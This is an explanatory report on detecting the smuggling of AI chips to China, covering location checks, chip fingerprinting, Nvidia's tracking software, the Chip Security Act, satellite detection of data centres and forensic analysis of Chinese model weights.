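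An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer, because the reply can't travel faster than light. A chip in Shenzhen therefore can't appear to be in Johor. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, since a nearby chip on a congested network can also reply slowly. The test is most useful to an owner who wants to prove that a chip is outside China. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed that BIS require foreign buyers to supply such proof periodically as a condition of importing chips.

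A second server narrows the area. If one in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the same chip within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of the city. This excludes Singapore and leaves part of Malaysia and a strip of the Indonesian coast. Near a border, the servers have to be very close to the chip. China is about 140 km from Hanoi, so a server in Hanoi would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China.

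Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tested the method on rented GPUs, using public measurement points around the world. For a machine supposedly in Sofia, the shortest round trip allowed a distance of up to 3,168 km, which ruled out Singapore and New York but not Reykjavik. For one of Nvidia's B200s, they had many more points send signals towards the machine, and 169 got replies. One reply was impossibly fast, which they attributed to an error in the measurement point's registered position. The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre. An older V100 had fewer measurement points nearby, and the test placed it within 270 km of its claimed site. Nobody was trying to cheat, so these results only show what a dense network can do when the host cooperates.

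### When a chip doesn't answer

A smuggler can keep a chip offline or block the challenges. The verifier then has to treat a missing response as a warning, so it needs a list of the chips that should respond, which a registry would supply.

In the earlier example, where a buyer had moved 50 of 1,000 chips, the inspector looked for only 40. A server could challenge all 1,000. If 1% of chips are away for repair, about ten would fail to respond at an honest site and about 60 at the dishonest one. An alarm set to go off at 25 silent chips would almost always catch the diversion, and fewer than one honest site in 10,000 would trigger it. These figures assume that chips go silent independently of one another, but a broken network connection could silence a whole building.

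The larger gap is in transport and storage. Avellar and Grunewald note that a chip can't respond until someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the test would miss a diversion on the way. The servers in the Super Micro case supposedly sat in a warehouse, and the buyer could have said they weren't responding because the data centre wasn't ready. A licence could require every chip to respond at least once by a deadline, perhaps 90 days after delivery. The dummy servers could not have met that requirement, because their stickers carried serial numbers but no keys.

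Avellar and Grunewald's proposal of random return requests may be more practical for chips in data centres that stay offline for security reasons. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults, so a small number of removals would add little to normal maintenance. But a two-day deadline leaves time to fly a chip in from another country, so they suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel started.

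Neither method shows who is using a chip, so a rental like INF Tech's in Indonesia would pass every time.

### The secret key

The timing test depends on the key staying inside the chip. Anyone who copied the key could move the chip and leave another computer in the authorised data centre to answer the challenges. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) points out that Nvidia did not design its protections to resist advanced attacks by someone who physically holds the chip. The paper proposes identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead.

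Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. Tee and Happel's program reveals them by making many parts of a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach the counter varies from chip to chip, and the program records that order as a fingerprint. A number called a seed changes which parts take part and when they start. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip. The verifier would later send the chip an unused seed and compare the resulting fingerprint with the one on record.

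They tested the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs as the record and the other two as the test. A single test run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval whose lower bound is 98.5%.

At the bottom of that interval, one round of checks on 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 errors. Even a perfect score on 24 chips is weak evidence about a large fleet, because 24 chips form only 276 pairs. If one pair in 10,000 were too similar to tell apart, a test of this size would probably contain no such pair, but each chip in a fleet of a million would have about 100 look-alikes. Tee and Happel say that larger tests would probably need more fingerprints per chip, and that researchers still have to check whether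 fingerprints survive transport, restarts, ageing and changes in temperature.

Alpay and Alpay used a different fingerprint, based on how long each part of the GPU takes to reach memory. It barely changed while they ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours. They also report telling chips apart with 100% accuracy, but they compared one RTX 5090 with one RTX PRO 6000, a different product. They acknowledge that this doesn't show their method can distinguish two chips of the same model. Tee and Happel therefore provide the better evidence on identification, while Alpay and Alpay provide some evidence on stability. Neither study tested both on a large group of identical chips.

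Speed may be a bigger obstacle than accuracy. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, so a 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner who made the program run 1% faster could use the time saved to hide a move. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem but don't report how much the running time varied.

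Alpay and Alpay measure network delay separately so that they don't have to time the fingerprint. They argue that the fingerprint would expose a proxy answering in the chip's place. But their network tests timed replies from the host's internet connection, so a fast reply shows where the connection is and only indirectly where the GPU is. Unless fingerprints become much faster or their timing much more consistent, a location check will still need a secret key.

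Better hardware could protect that key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor that would accompany the AI chip and could run the location test. Once such processors existed, adding the test would probably take less than a year. Scher and Thiergart note that strong versions of the processor would make location less important, because a government could enforce rules on the chip wherever it was.

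### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as an optional program that data-centre operators would install themselves. The software also uses the chips' confidential computing functions, which protect data and can prove a chip's identity. Nvidia planned to support Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to add the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

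The product is called Fleet Intelligence and is mainly meant to help operators monitor their chips' health and performance. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could show which country a chip was in. That would be enough for most export cases, where the question is whether a chip has entered China.

Nvidia has gradually made the software less optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that by early November 2026 cloud companies in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

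Nvidia announced a wider requirement on 30 November, days before its chief executive testified to Congress. Some cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing ("neoclouds") will have to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. By comparison, Megaspeed alone imported around 136,000.

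Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirements or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The announcement concerns specialist cloud companies, so it may not cover companies that buy chips for their own use or resellers that never install them. With the software, BIS will still rely on a supplier's report of measurements taken by servers the supplier runs. But a measured reply time is better evidence than a buyer's signature on an end-user certificate.

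### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn some of this into law. Eight House members from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Trump administration had given lawmakers feedback but had not endorsed the measure.

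On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the bill to the final defence package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks who said the bill's text had changed little. Congress still had to pass the package, and the president had to sign it, before the bill could become law. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, so the bill's chances are good.

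The version of the bill that the House committee passed would require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism could be software or hardware, but it could also be "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would choose which to require. This is looser than the requirement to track chips that press accounts often describe. For example, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says chipmakers would have to track where their processors are. The department would have up to a year from enactment to impose the requirement, so if the president signs the bill in December 2026, chips might not need a mechanism until December 2027.

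Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a "periodic" audit could give owners time to move chips before inspectors arrive. This seems right, although the wording doesn't prevent the department from choosing random visits or reply-time tests. The bill's effect will depend heavily on that choice, because a yearly inventory would add little to existing end-use checks, while a daily challenge could reveal a missing shipment within days after its chips stop responding.

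### The objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), drawing on an MIT Technology Review interview, reports his claim and adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. Nvidia has since made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers, so it is hard to argue that such a system can't be built. Researchers have also built a basic prototype on H100s.

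Nvidia argued in 2025 that tracking would be easy to fool, according to former congressional staff whose accounts were reported by the news outlet Semafor and repeated in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald accept that determined owners could evade the system, including by compromising the servers that send the challenges. They would use it to decide where to send inspectors, which requires much less certainty than a prosecution. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for the bill, says the trade associations want the technology proven at global scale before any requirement takes effect, but oppose the deployment that would prove it. Starting with a few high-risk countries would be one way to resolve this impasse.

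Nvidia's lobbyists also warned that tracking would create security holes. A location check only requires the chip to sign a random number, not to let anyone read the owner's data or switch the chip off. But any new software that accepts outside messages gives attackers something to probe, and Fleet Intelligence collects much more than reply times. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says an earlier draft of the bill barred features that would weaken a chip's security or disable it without due process. These safeguards reduce the risk only if someone outside Nvidia tests the code.

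Chinese officials suspect that such features could hide American controls. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied this, and its chief security officer wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*. An openly announced location check differs from a secret backdoor, and the bill would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. However, Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips be required to verify a licence before running. That gives foreign buyers some reason to worry that tracking is a first step, and could make Huawei's chips more attractive to them.

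Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread over a million chips, even the higher figure is $12.50 per chip annually, or about 0.04% of the price of a $30,000 chip. These figures leave out what operators would spend on installing the software and investigating chips that don't respond.

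A new requirement can do least about chips already smuggled into China. Their owners have no reason to install an update, and the chips may run for years. Updates could still help with older chips that have honest owners. If most of the H100s sold to Malaysia began responding to location checks, investigators could concentrate on the buyers whose chips did not. CNAS argued that this would also give officials real data on the scale of smuggling and identify which exporters and later buyers had handled each missing chip.

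## Can a hidden AI data centre be seen from outside?

A smuggler can stop a chip from responding to location checks, but thousands of working chips still need a building, power and cooling. Outsiders can look for these without the owner's help. Epoch AI argues in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the cooling equipment at a very large site is hard to hide. Smaller sites are easier to hide.

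### What shows on the outside

Construction is usually the first sign. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent enough to show when builders clear land and put on roofs, but too coarse to show equipment. The next step in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is to look for cooling units, backup generators and a substation in sharper images. The cooling units are rectangles with fans on top, and the generators stand in rows beside the building. American substations look like grey slabs covered in electrical equipment, while Chinese ones are often inside a building, with only the cables showing.

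Researchers look for these features together because a warehouse can have the same large, flat roof. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests that a building with only lorries and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. But some data centres lack the usual signs. Water-cooled chillers are generally indoors, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious fans outside.

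Heat can show whether the machines are running, since nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a site has started operating. Foreign researchers are unlikely to get permission to fly drones over a sensitive site in China, but they can use public thermal images from the Landsat satellites. The pixels in those images are about 100 metres wide, which may be enough to notice a large hot building. Neither kind of thermal image can show whether the chips inside are Nvidia's or Huawei's.

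Paperwork can be more specific. American companies normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often gives their number and capacity. Chinese investment approvals and tenders sometimes name the chips a developer wants. A job advertisement for engineers who know a particular Nvidia chip suggests that the employer has those chips or expects to get them.

Internet scans can also reveal equipment. Services such as Shodan and Censys send requests to public internet addresses and record the replies. If an operator leaves a monitoring page open by mistake, anyone who finds it may be able to read the model of each chip in a server. A careful operator keeps such pages off the public internet, so a scan that finds none is very weak evidence that no equipment is there.

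### How much power the chips need

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment. It then adds an allowance for cooling and electrical losses at peak demand, which is 20% at sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon and 40% at other sites. With the 40% allowance, a site needs about 2 kilowatts for each H100. The same calculation gives about 2.8 kilowatts for a B200, which does more than twice as much work as an H100.

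| Chips | Whole site with H100s | Whole site with B200s | How far it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 MW | 2.8 MW | Hardly at all; it could occupy part of an existing factory or data centre |
| 10,000 | 20 MW | 28 MW | Little; many factories and ordinary data centres use this much |
| 100,000 | 200 MW | 280 MW | Clearly, if the cooling equipment and generators are outdoors |

An analyst would recognise a hidden AI data centre more by its equipment than by its electricity use, because even a 200-megawatt load could be a small aluminium smelter.

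Public researchers have mostly studied large sites. The 96 data centres in Epoch AI's database average about 157 megawatts of IT power (the power that reaches the computing equipment), enough for 110,000 H100s. The Federation of American Scientists limited its research mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings with no distinctive features. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts is enough for 25,000 H100s, so a site with 10,000 would fall well below that limit.

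### Estimating capacity from above

Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity by counting the cooling units and their fans and measuring their size. It compares them with the specifications of hundreds of products to work out how much heat the units can remove, then uses that to estimate the IT power and, from that, the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha, the method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit document.

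Product specifications suggest the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have been between 77% and 118% of the other figures it could find for the same sites. It expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, Epoch AI adjusted its model using some of the same reference data, so the errors could be larger at unfamiliar sites.

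Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got a power estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They caught the mistake because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power, but a 30% error would have been harder to notice.

Converting power into chips is a greater difficulty for anyone trying to detect smuggling. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner probably has. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 199,000 H100-equivalents for 237 megawatts of IT power, while Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives 123,000 for 221 megawatts at a Chinese site. The Google estimate has 62% more compute for only 7% more power because the two estimates are based on chips of different efficiency. An estimate that assumes the type of chip can't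 show whether a Chinese site has smuggled Nvidia chips.

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where permits are often public and few owners have a reason to hide their data centres.

### The data centres in western China

Searching a large region for data centres from above is expensive without a lead. The Federation of American Scientists gives a price range for commercial images that starts at $15 per square kilometre. At that price, a single set covering Xinjiang would cost about $25 million. A government with its own satellites doesn't have to buy images, but its analysts still have to decide where to look.

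For *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (July 2025), Bloomberg first examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings. In the last quarter of 2024, local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai approved 39 data-centre projects. The developers planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in total, which they could not legally buy without American licences, and Washington had not granted any.

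By June 2025 at least seven projects were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). About 70% of the planned computing power was to be in one compound in Yiwu, a remote county in Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts that share at around 80,500 chips.

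One developer was Nyocor, a Tianjin energy company that mainly sells wind and solar power. It planned to install 625 servers, which would hold 5,000 chips at eight per server. The Decoder's article on the *Bloomberg* investigation describes a first phase of 250 servers, which Nyocor would lease to Infinigence AI, a company that supplies computing power to AI developers.

The reporter James Mayger then travelled to Yiwu, a four-hour flight and a long drive from Beijing. In Bloomberg's *China's Plans to Make AI a Utility* (2025), he describes finding construction and large, almost windowless buildings at the coordinates his colleagues had given him. He says he had never seen a data centre before. Eight operators in Yiwu ignored or rejected Bloomberg's interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled.

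The documents showed that developers had asked for restricted chips and that local governments had approved the projects, and the visit confirmed that building was under way in the right place. Neither showed that the chips had arrived, and the documents did not explain how the developers would get them. Bloomberg said it had found no evidence that China had amassed 115,000 restricted chips or could do so. It also had no evidence that anyone had sent smaller numbers to centralised sites. Even so, Asia Business Daily's headline, *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, presented the plan as a completed acquisition.

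There were reasons to doubt the plans. Local authorities offered free electricity quotas and operating subsidies, which gave developers an incentive to promise impressive equipment. Nvidia replied that posting a web page about restricted products is not the same as building a working data centre, and that it does not support or repair such products. People familiar with American smuggling investigations told Bloomberg they knew of no network that could bring more than 100,000 chips to one place. Two senior Biden administration officials had estimated that about 25,000 restricted chips were in China, though others said there was no agreed figure.

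The doubts about smugglers' capacity look weaker now. The Super Micro indictment, eight months later, concerned a single buyer that had ordered about as many chips as the Yiwu compound was meant to hold. The indictment is evidence of more smuggling, but not evidence that any of those chips are in Yiwu.

Satellite images could test part of the plan. If all 80,500 chips were H100s, the Yiwu compound would need about 160 megawatts. Cooling for only 20 megawatts would mean that most of the chips could not be running there, but cooling for 160 would not confirm their presence, because the halls could still be empty or full of Huawei servers. Allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4, a cooling-based estimate of 160 megawatts would be consistent with 57,000 to 113,000 H100s. That range is so wide that the estimate could miss the addition or removal of all 25,000 chips in the officials' estimate.

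### Documents about chips already installed

In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. Reuters' *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI projects* valued projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips at over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) in total. That figure includes buildings and power systems as well as chips, and covers both planned and finished installations. For example, a company in Gansu province awarded a construction contract for a site meant to hold about 3,072 H100s and H200s, but the tender documents don't show whether the chips were delivered.

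Some sites were already running. Baptista's *Factbox-China's $3 billion-plus pipeline of Nvidia-powered AI data centres* cites a March 2025 announcement by Wuxi's city government that a cluster of Nvidia H800s had entered operation. The announcement is much better evidence that chips had arrived, but it isn't evidence that anyone had smuggled them, because Nvidia designed the H800 for China and could sell it there until the United States tightened its rules in October 2023.

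Loan records have provided stronger evidence of restricted imports. The company Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan from a local bank and offered an Nvidia GB300 NVL72 as collateral, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. The NVL72 is a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, about the size of a very large fridge. Satellites could not see it inside a building, but the bank's filing gave its serial number. Reporters entered the number in a public warranty database and found that the manufacturer was Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company.

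This filing is more convincing than a developer's plan because a lender has a reason to check that its collateral exists. The warranty database confirms that the serial number belongs to a real rack, but only the loan documents place that rack in Shanghai. Neither source shows how it got there. Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought it, so tracing the route would again require the seller's records.

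Other evidence was consistent with the filing. Shanghai Shuoyao had advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s at an office complex about half a kilometre from the data centre. The site's construction plans specified more processing power than Huawei's chips could easily provide with the available electricity. Bloomberg also found a record of an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to another company at the site. The customs document listed the goods as "storage chassis", but at about $264,000 each they cost far more than storage equipment normally does. Megaspeed used a rendering of the project in an investor presentation. However, Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted hardware to the site, and the company denies wrongdoing.

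### Should investigators follow chips or look for buildings?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that following chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so there are few places to start counting. A search for data centres would turn up many irrelevant ones, including some that handle classified government work, because more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI when Scher and Thiergart wrote the paper.

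Scher and Thiergart argue mainly that a state could disperse its chips, dividing 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 and linking them to train one model. They estimate that each site would need about 6 megawatts. Epoch AI's allowances for cooling and other equipment raise this to 10 megawatts, which is still a small industrial load. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, so a state might not need to build new ones. Communication between sites would slow training, but Scher and Thiergart think a government determined to break an agreement could afford a 30% increase in cost.

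More efficient chips would make each site even smaller. Scher and Thiergart report that the work a chip does per watt increases by a factor of 1.6 each year. If that continues, compute that needs 200 megawatts now will need about 50 in three years. A state that depends on smuggled older chips would benefit less.

Chips are hard to trace once investigators have lost track of them, as with those already smuggled into China. Foreigners also can't count Huawei's chips at the factory unless China lets them in. In both cases, looking for the data centres may provide leads that export records can't. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres.

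The Federation of American Scientists agrees with Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz (2024) that satellites can't see the number or type of chips, but it still values images as an independent check on construction and a rough guide to capacity. In its case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, official timelines and company statements did not always match the images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. It describes satellite images and public documents as useful but less robust supplements to methods such as whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

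Like location checks, images can help an inspectorate choose where to go, if it has the right to inspect. Suppose a country has 2,000 ordinary industrial sites and five hidden AI data centres of similar size. Analysts flag four of the five, but also wrongly flag 100 (5%) of the ordinary sites. Inspectors who visit all 104 flagged sites will find four of the hidden data centres. If they instead chose 104 of the 2,005 sites at random, they would most likely find none.

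Spreading chips across many sites makes them harder to find. If analysts have a 90% chance of noticing a single site with 100,000 chips, they will probably find all the chips at once. If the owner splits the chips equally among 20 sites, each with a 2% chance of being noticed, analysts have about a 33% chance of noticing at least one, and each site holds only 5% of the chips. After finding one site, analysts could find others by tracing shared suppliers, network links or staff.

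Dispersal also makes chips harder to follow, though not by as much. Small orders don't need more power than the local supply can provide, as the Thai buyer's apparently did, and end-use checks require visits to 20 places instead of one. But the same number of chips left the factory, and if a registry recorded each serial number, its checks would find 5,000 chips missing whether they were at one site or 20.

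## What do published weights reveal about the chips that made them?

A model's weights file can sometimes show whose chips were used to make it. Satellite images can suggest how much power a data centre uses, but not whose chips are inside. On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a non-profit called Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of six models from four Chinese companies whose weights anyone can download. He concluded that all six began on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence. According to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, he calls the method "checkpoint forensics" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights).

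### How a chip leaves a pattern

Every weight needs a value before training starts. Developers use random-looking numbers, because weights that all began the same would tend to learn the same thing. A formula produces these numbers from another number, called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. PyTorch, the training software most developers use, relies on a formula called Philox.

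A large model needs billions of starting values, so PyTorch divides the job of generating them among many workers, called threads, that run side by side on the chip. Each thread puts its own sequence of numbers into the weights at regular intervals. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 threads share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97. If 40 share it, the same thread puts the same numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81. Anyone who knows the seed can recalculate the numbers, find their positions in the weights, and work out how many threads there were.

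On a real chip, the number of threads depends on the number of processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Each unit can run 2,048 threads on all of these chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. A thread's second number therefore lands 270,336 positions after its first on a Hopper chip, 303,104 on a B200 and 311,296 on a GB200.

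Small tables of weights don't reveal which chip made them, because the first 270,336 values in a table are identical on all of these chips. If each row holds 4,096 weights, the layouts differ only after row 66. Similarly, in the simplified example, positions 1 to 40 hold each worker's first number whether there are 40 workers or 48.

Training changes most of a model's weights but can leave some unchanged. A model's vocabulary usually includes entries for symbols that never occur in the training data, and the rows of weights for those entries can keep their exact starting values. Other weights change but still bear a weak statistical resemblance to their starting values.

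### Finding the seed

DePue didn't know the seeds or the layouts in advance, so he searched about six trillion combinations of the two. Among that many, some wrong combinations will fit fairly well by luck. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best of six trillion should be a little over 7 standard deviations above the average. DePue's own statistical model put the strongest accidental match near 8. He reports that the best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385. He also tested each recovered seed and layout on weights he had kept out of the search.

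DePue reports that DeepSeek's V3 (2024) and V4-Flash (2026) started from the same seed. In the most convincing test, he ran unmodified PyTorch with that seed on a real H100 and a real B300. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 starting values that had survived in V3, according to the Russian article *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). The B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the last eight. Some accounts give the B300's score as 461, which combines the exact and close matches.

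Neither chip could reproduce the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. The layout can explain why one model fits the H100 and the other the B300, but the seed can't, because it was the same for both.

DePue did a smaller test on Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that US officials had alleged relied on Blackwells. A rented GB200 reproduced all 13 of the preserved rows he tried. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese account, describes these as very high correlations, so they may not all be exact matches. The published accounts describe no tests on physical Blackwells for the other four models, so their identification depends on the search.

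He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. With only 24 models, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy still extends down to about 86%. Developers who disclose their hardware also have no reason to disguise it, so the test can't show how well the method would work against one that was trying to.

### The six models

| Developer | Model | Processing units | Matching Nvidia chips | Test on a real Blackwell |
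|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | 148 | B200 or B300 | B300 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | GB200 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1-Pro | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 148 | B200 or B300 | None reported |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | None reported |

The companies released all six after the start of April 2026. Earlier models from the same four developers match Hopper chips.

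The table contains at most five separate training runs, because Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, and K3.1-Pro inherited K3's pattern. A model can also contain both inherited and newer patterns. *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period, with a small part that matches a B200 or B300. That would make sense if Moonshot added the part later, since new weights need their own starting values.

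DeepSeek's two models have different layouts. If both readings are right, the company had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in large racks, like the one Shanghai Shuoyao offered its bank as collateral. These racks have fewer buyers than ordinary eight-chip servers, which could help an investigator narrow the search.

A Hopper reading is much less useful for enforcing export controls. The H800, H100 and H200 all produce the same pattern, so the method can't distinguish a model that began on lawfully bought H800s from one that began on smuggled H100s.

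The newest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all appear to have been trained on Hopper chips. Each result applies to only one model, though, so the companies may also have other chips, including Blackwells. Tencent, for example, may have used the Blackwells it arranged to rent from a Japanese provider for other models or for answering users' questions. Zhipu says it trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips, as Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) notes.

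### Could they have been AMD chips?

Nvidia's American competitor AMD makes the MI300X, a chip with 304 processing units. DePue tested one with only 148 or 152 of them active and got the same layouts as on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the layout alone can't rule out AMD.

DePue ran a second test on V4-Flash. Nvidia and AMD chips do some of the arithmetic slightly differently, which occasionally changes a starting value. He found 377 preserved starting values for which the two would have produced different results. Of these, 363 matched the Nvidia result and none matched the AMD result. The remaining 14 matched neither, perhaps because training had changed them slightly.

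He couldn't settle the question this way for the other five models. He thinks AMD is unlikely because a developer would have had to switch off the same unusual number of units on every chip that produced the starting values. This argument seems strong for MiniMax-M3, because 148 would be a strange number of units to choose. It is somewhat weaker for the four models with 152, because that is exactly half of 304 and a developer might have a practical reason to divide each chip in two.

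AMD hardware is the only alternative to Nvidia's Blackwell chips that DePue's group identified. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the United States also restricts exports of this AMD hardware to China, so even if one of the models began on AMD chips, its developer would still have to explain how it got them.

### From starting values to training

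A few chips can produce the starting values quickly, while training takes thousands of chips for weeks. A developer could therefore create the starting values on a handful of Blackwells, save them, and train the model on other chips. The report claims only that the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", but many headlines announced that the companies had trained their models on Blackwells.

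The inference is reasonable because developers normally create the starting values at the beginning of the training program, on the chips that will run it. The 24 test models also support it. Their developers had disclosed the chips used for training, and the starting values came from the same kind of chip.

But a developer can add other chips later. *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, from the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, finds that Chinese developers increasingly mix in domestic chips, notably Huawei's. If a training run started on Blackwells and finished partly on Huawei chips, the published weights would show only the Blackwells. Epoch AI's evidence from job advertisements makes a complete switch to Chinese chips less likely. Its best guess is that Chinese developers often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them to pre-train large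 models, which is the first and usually longest stage of training.

### How many chips?

The weights don't record how many chips were used in training, so DePue estimated the total computation from each model's size and the amount of training data, then worked out how many Blackwells could have done it in a plausible time. For V4-Flash, he got 1,000 to 1,500 chips running for six to eight weeks at 35% of their rated speed.

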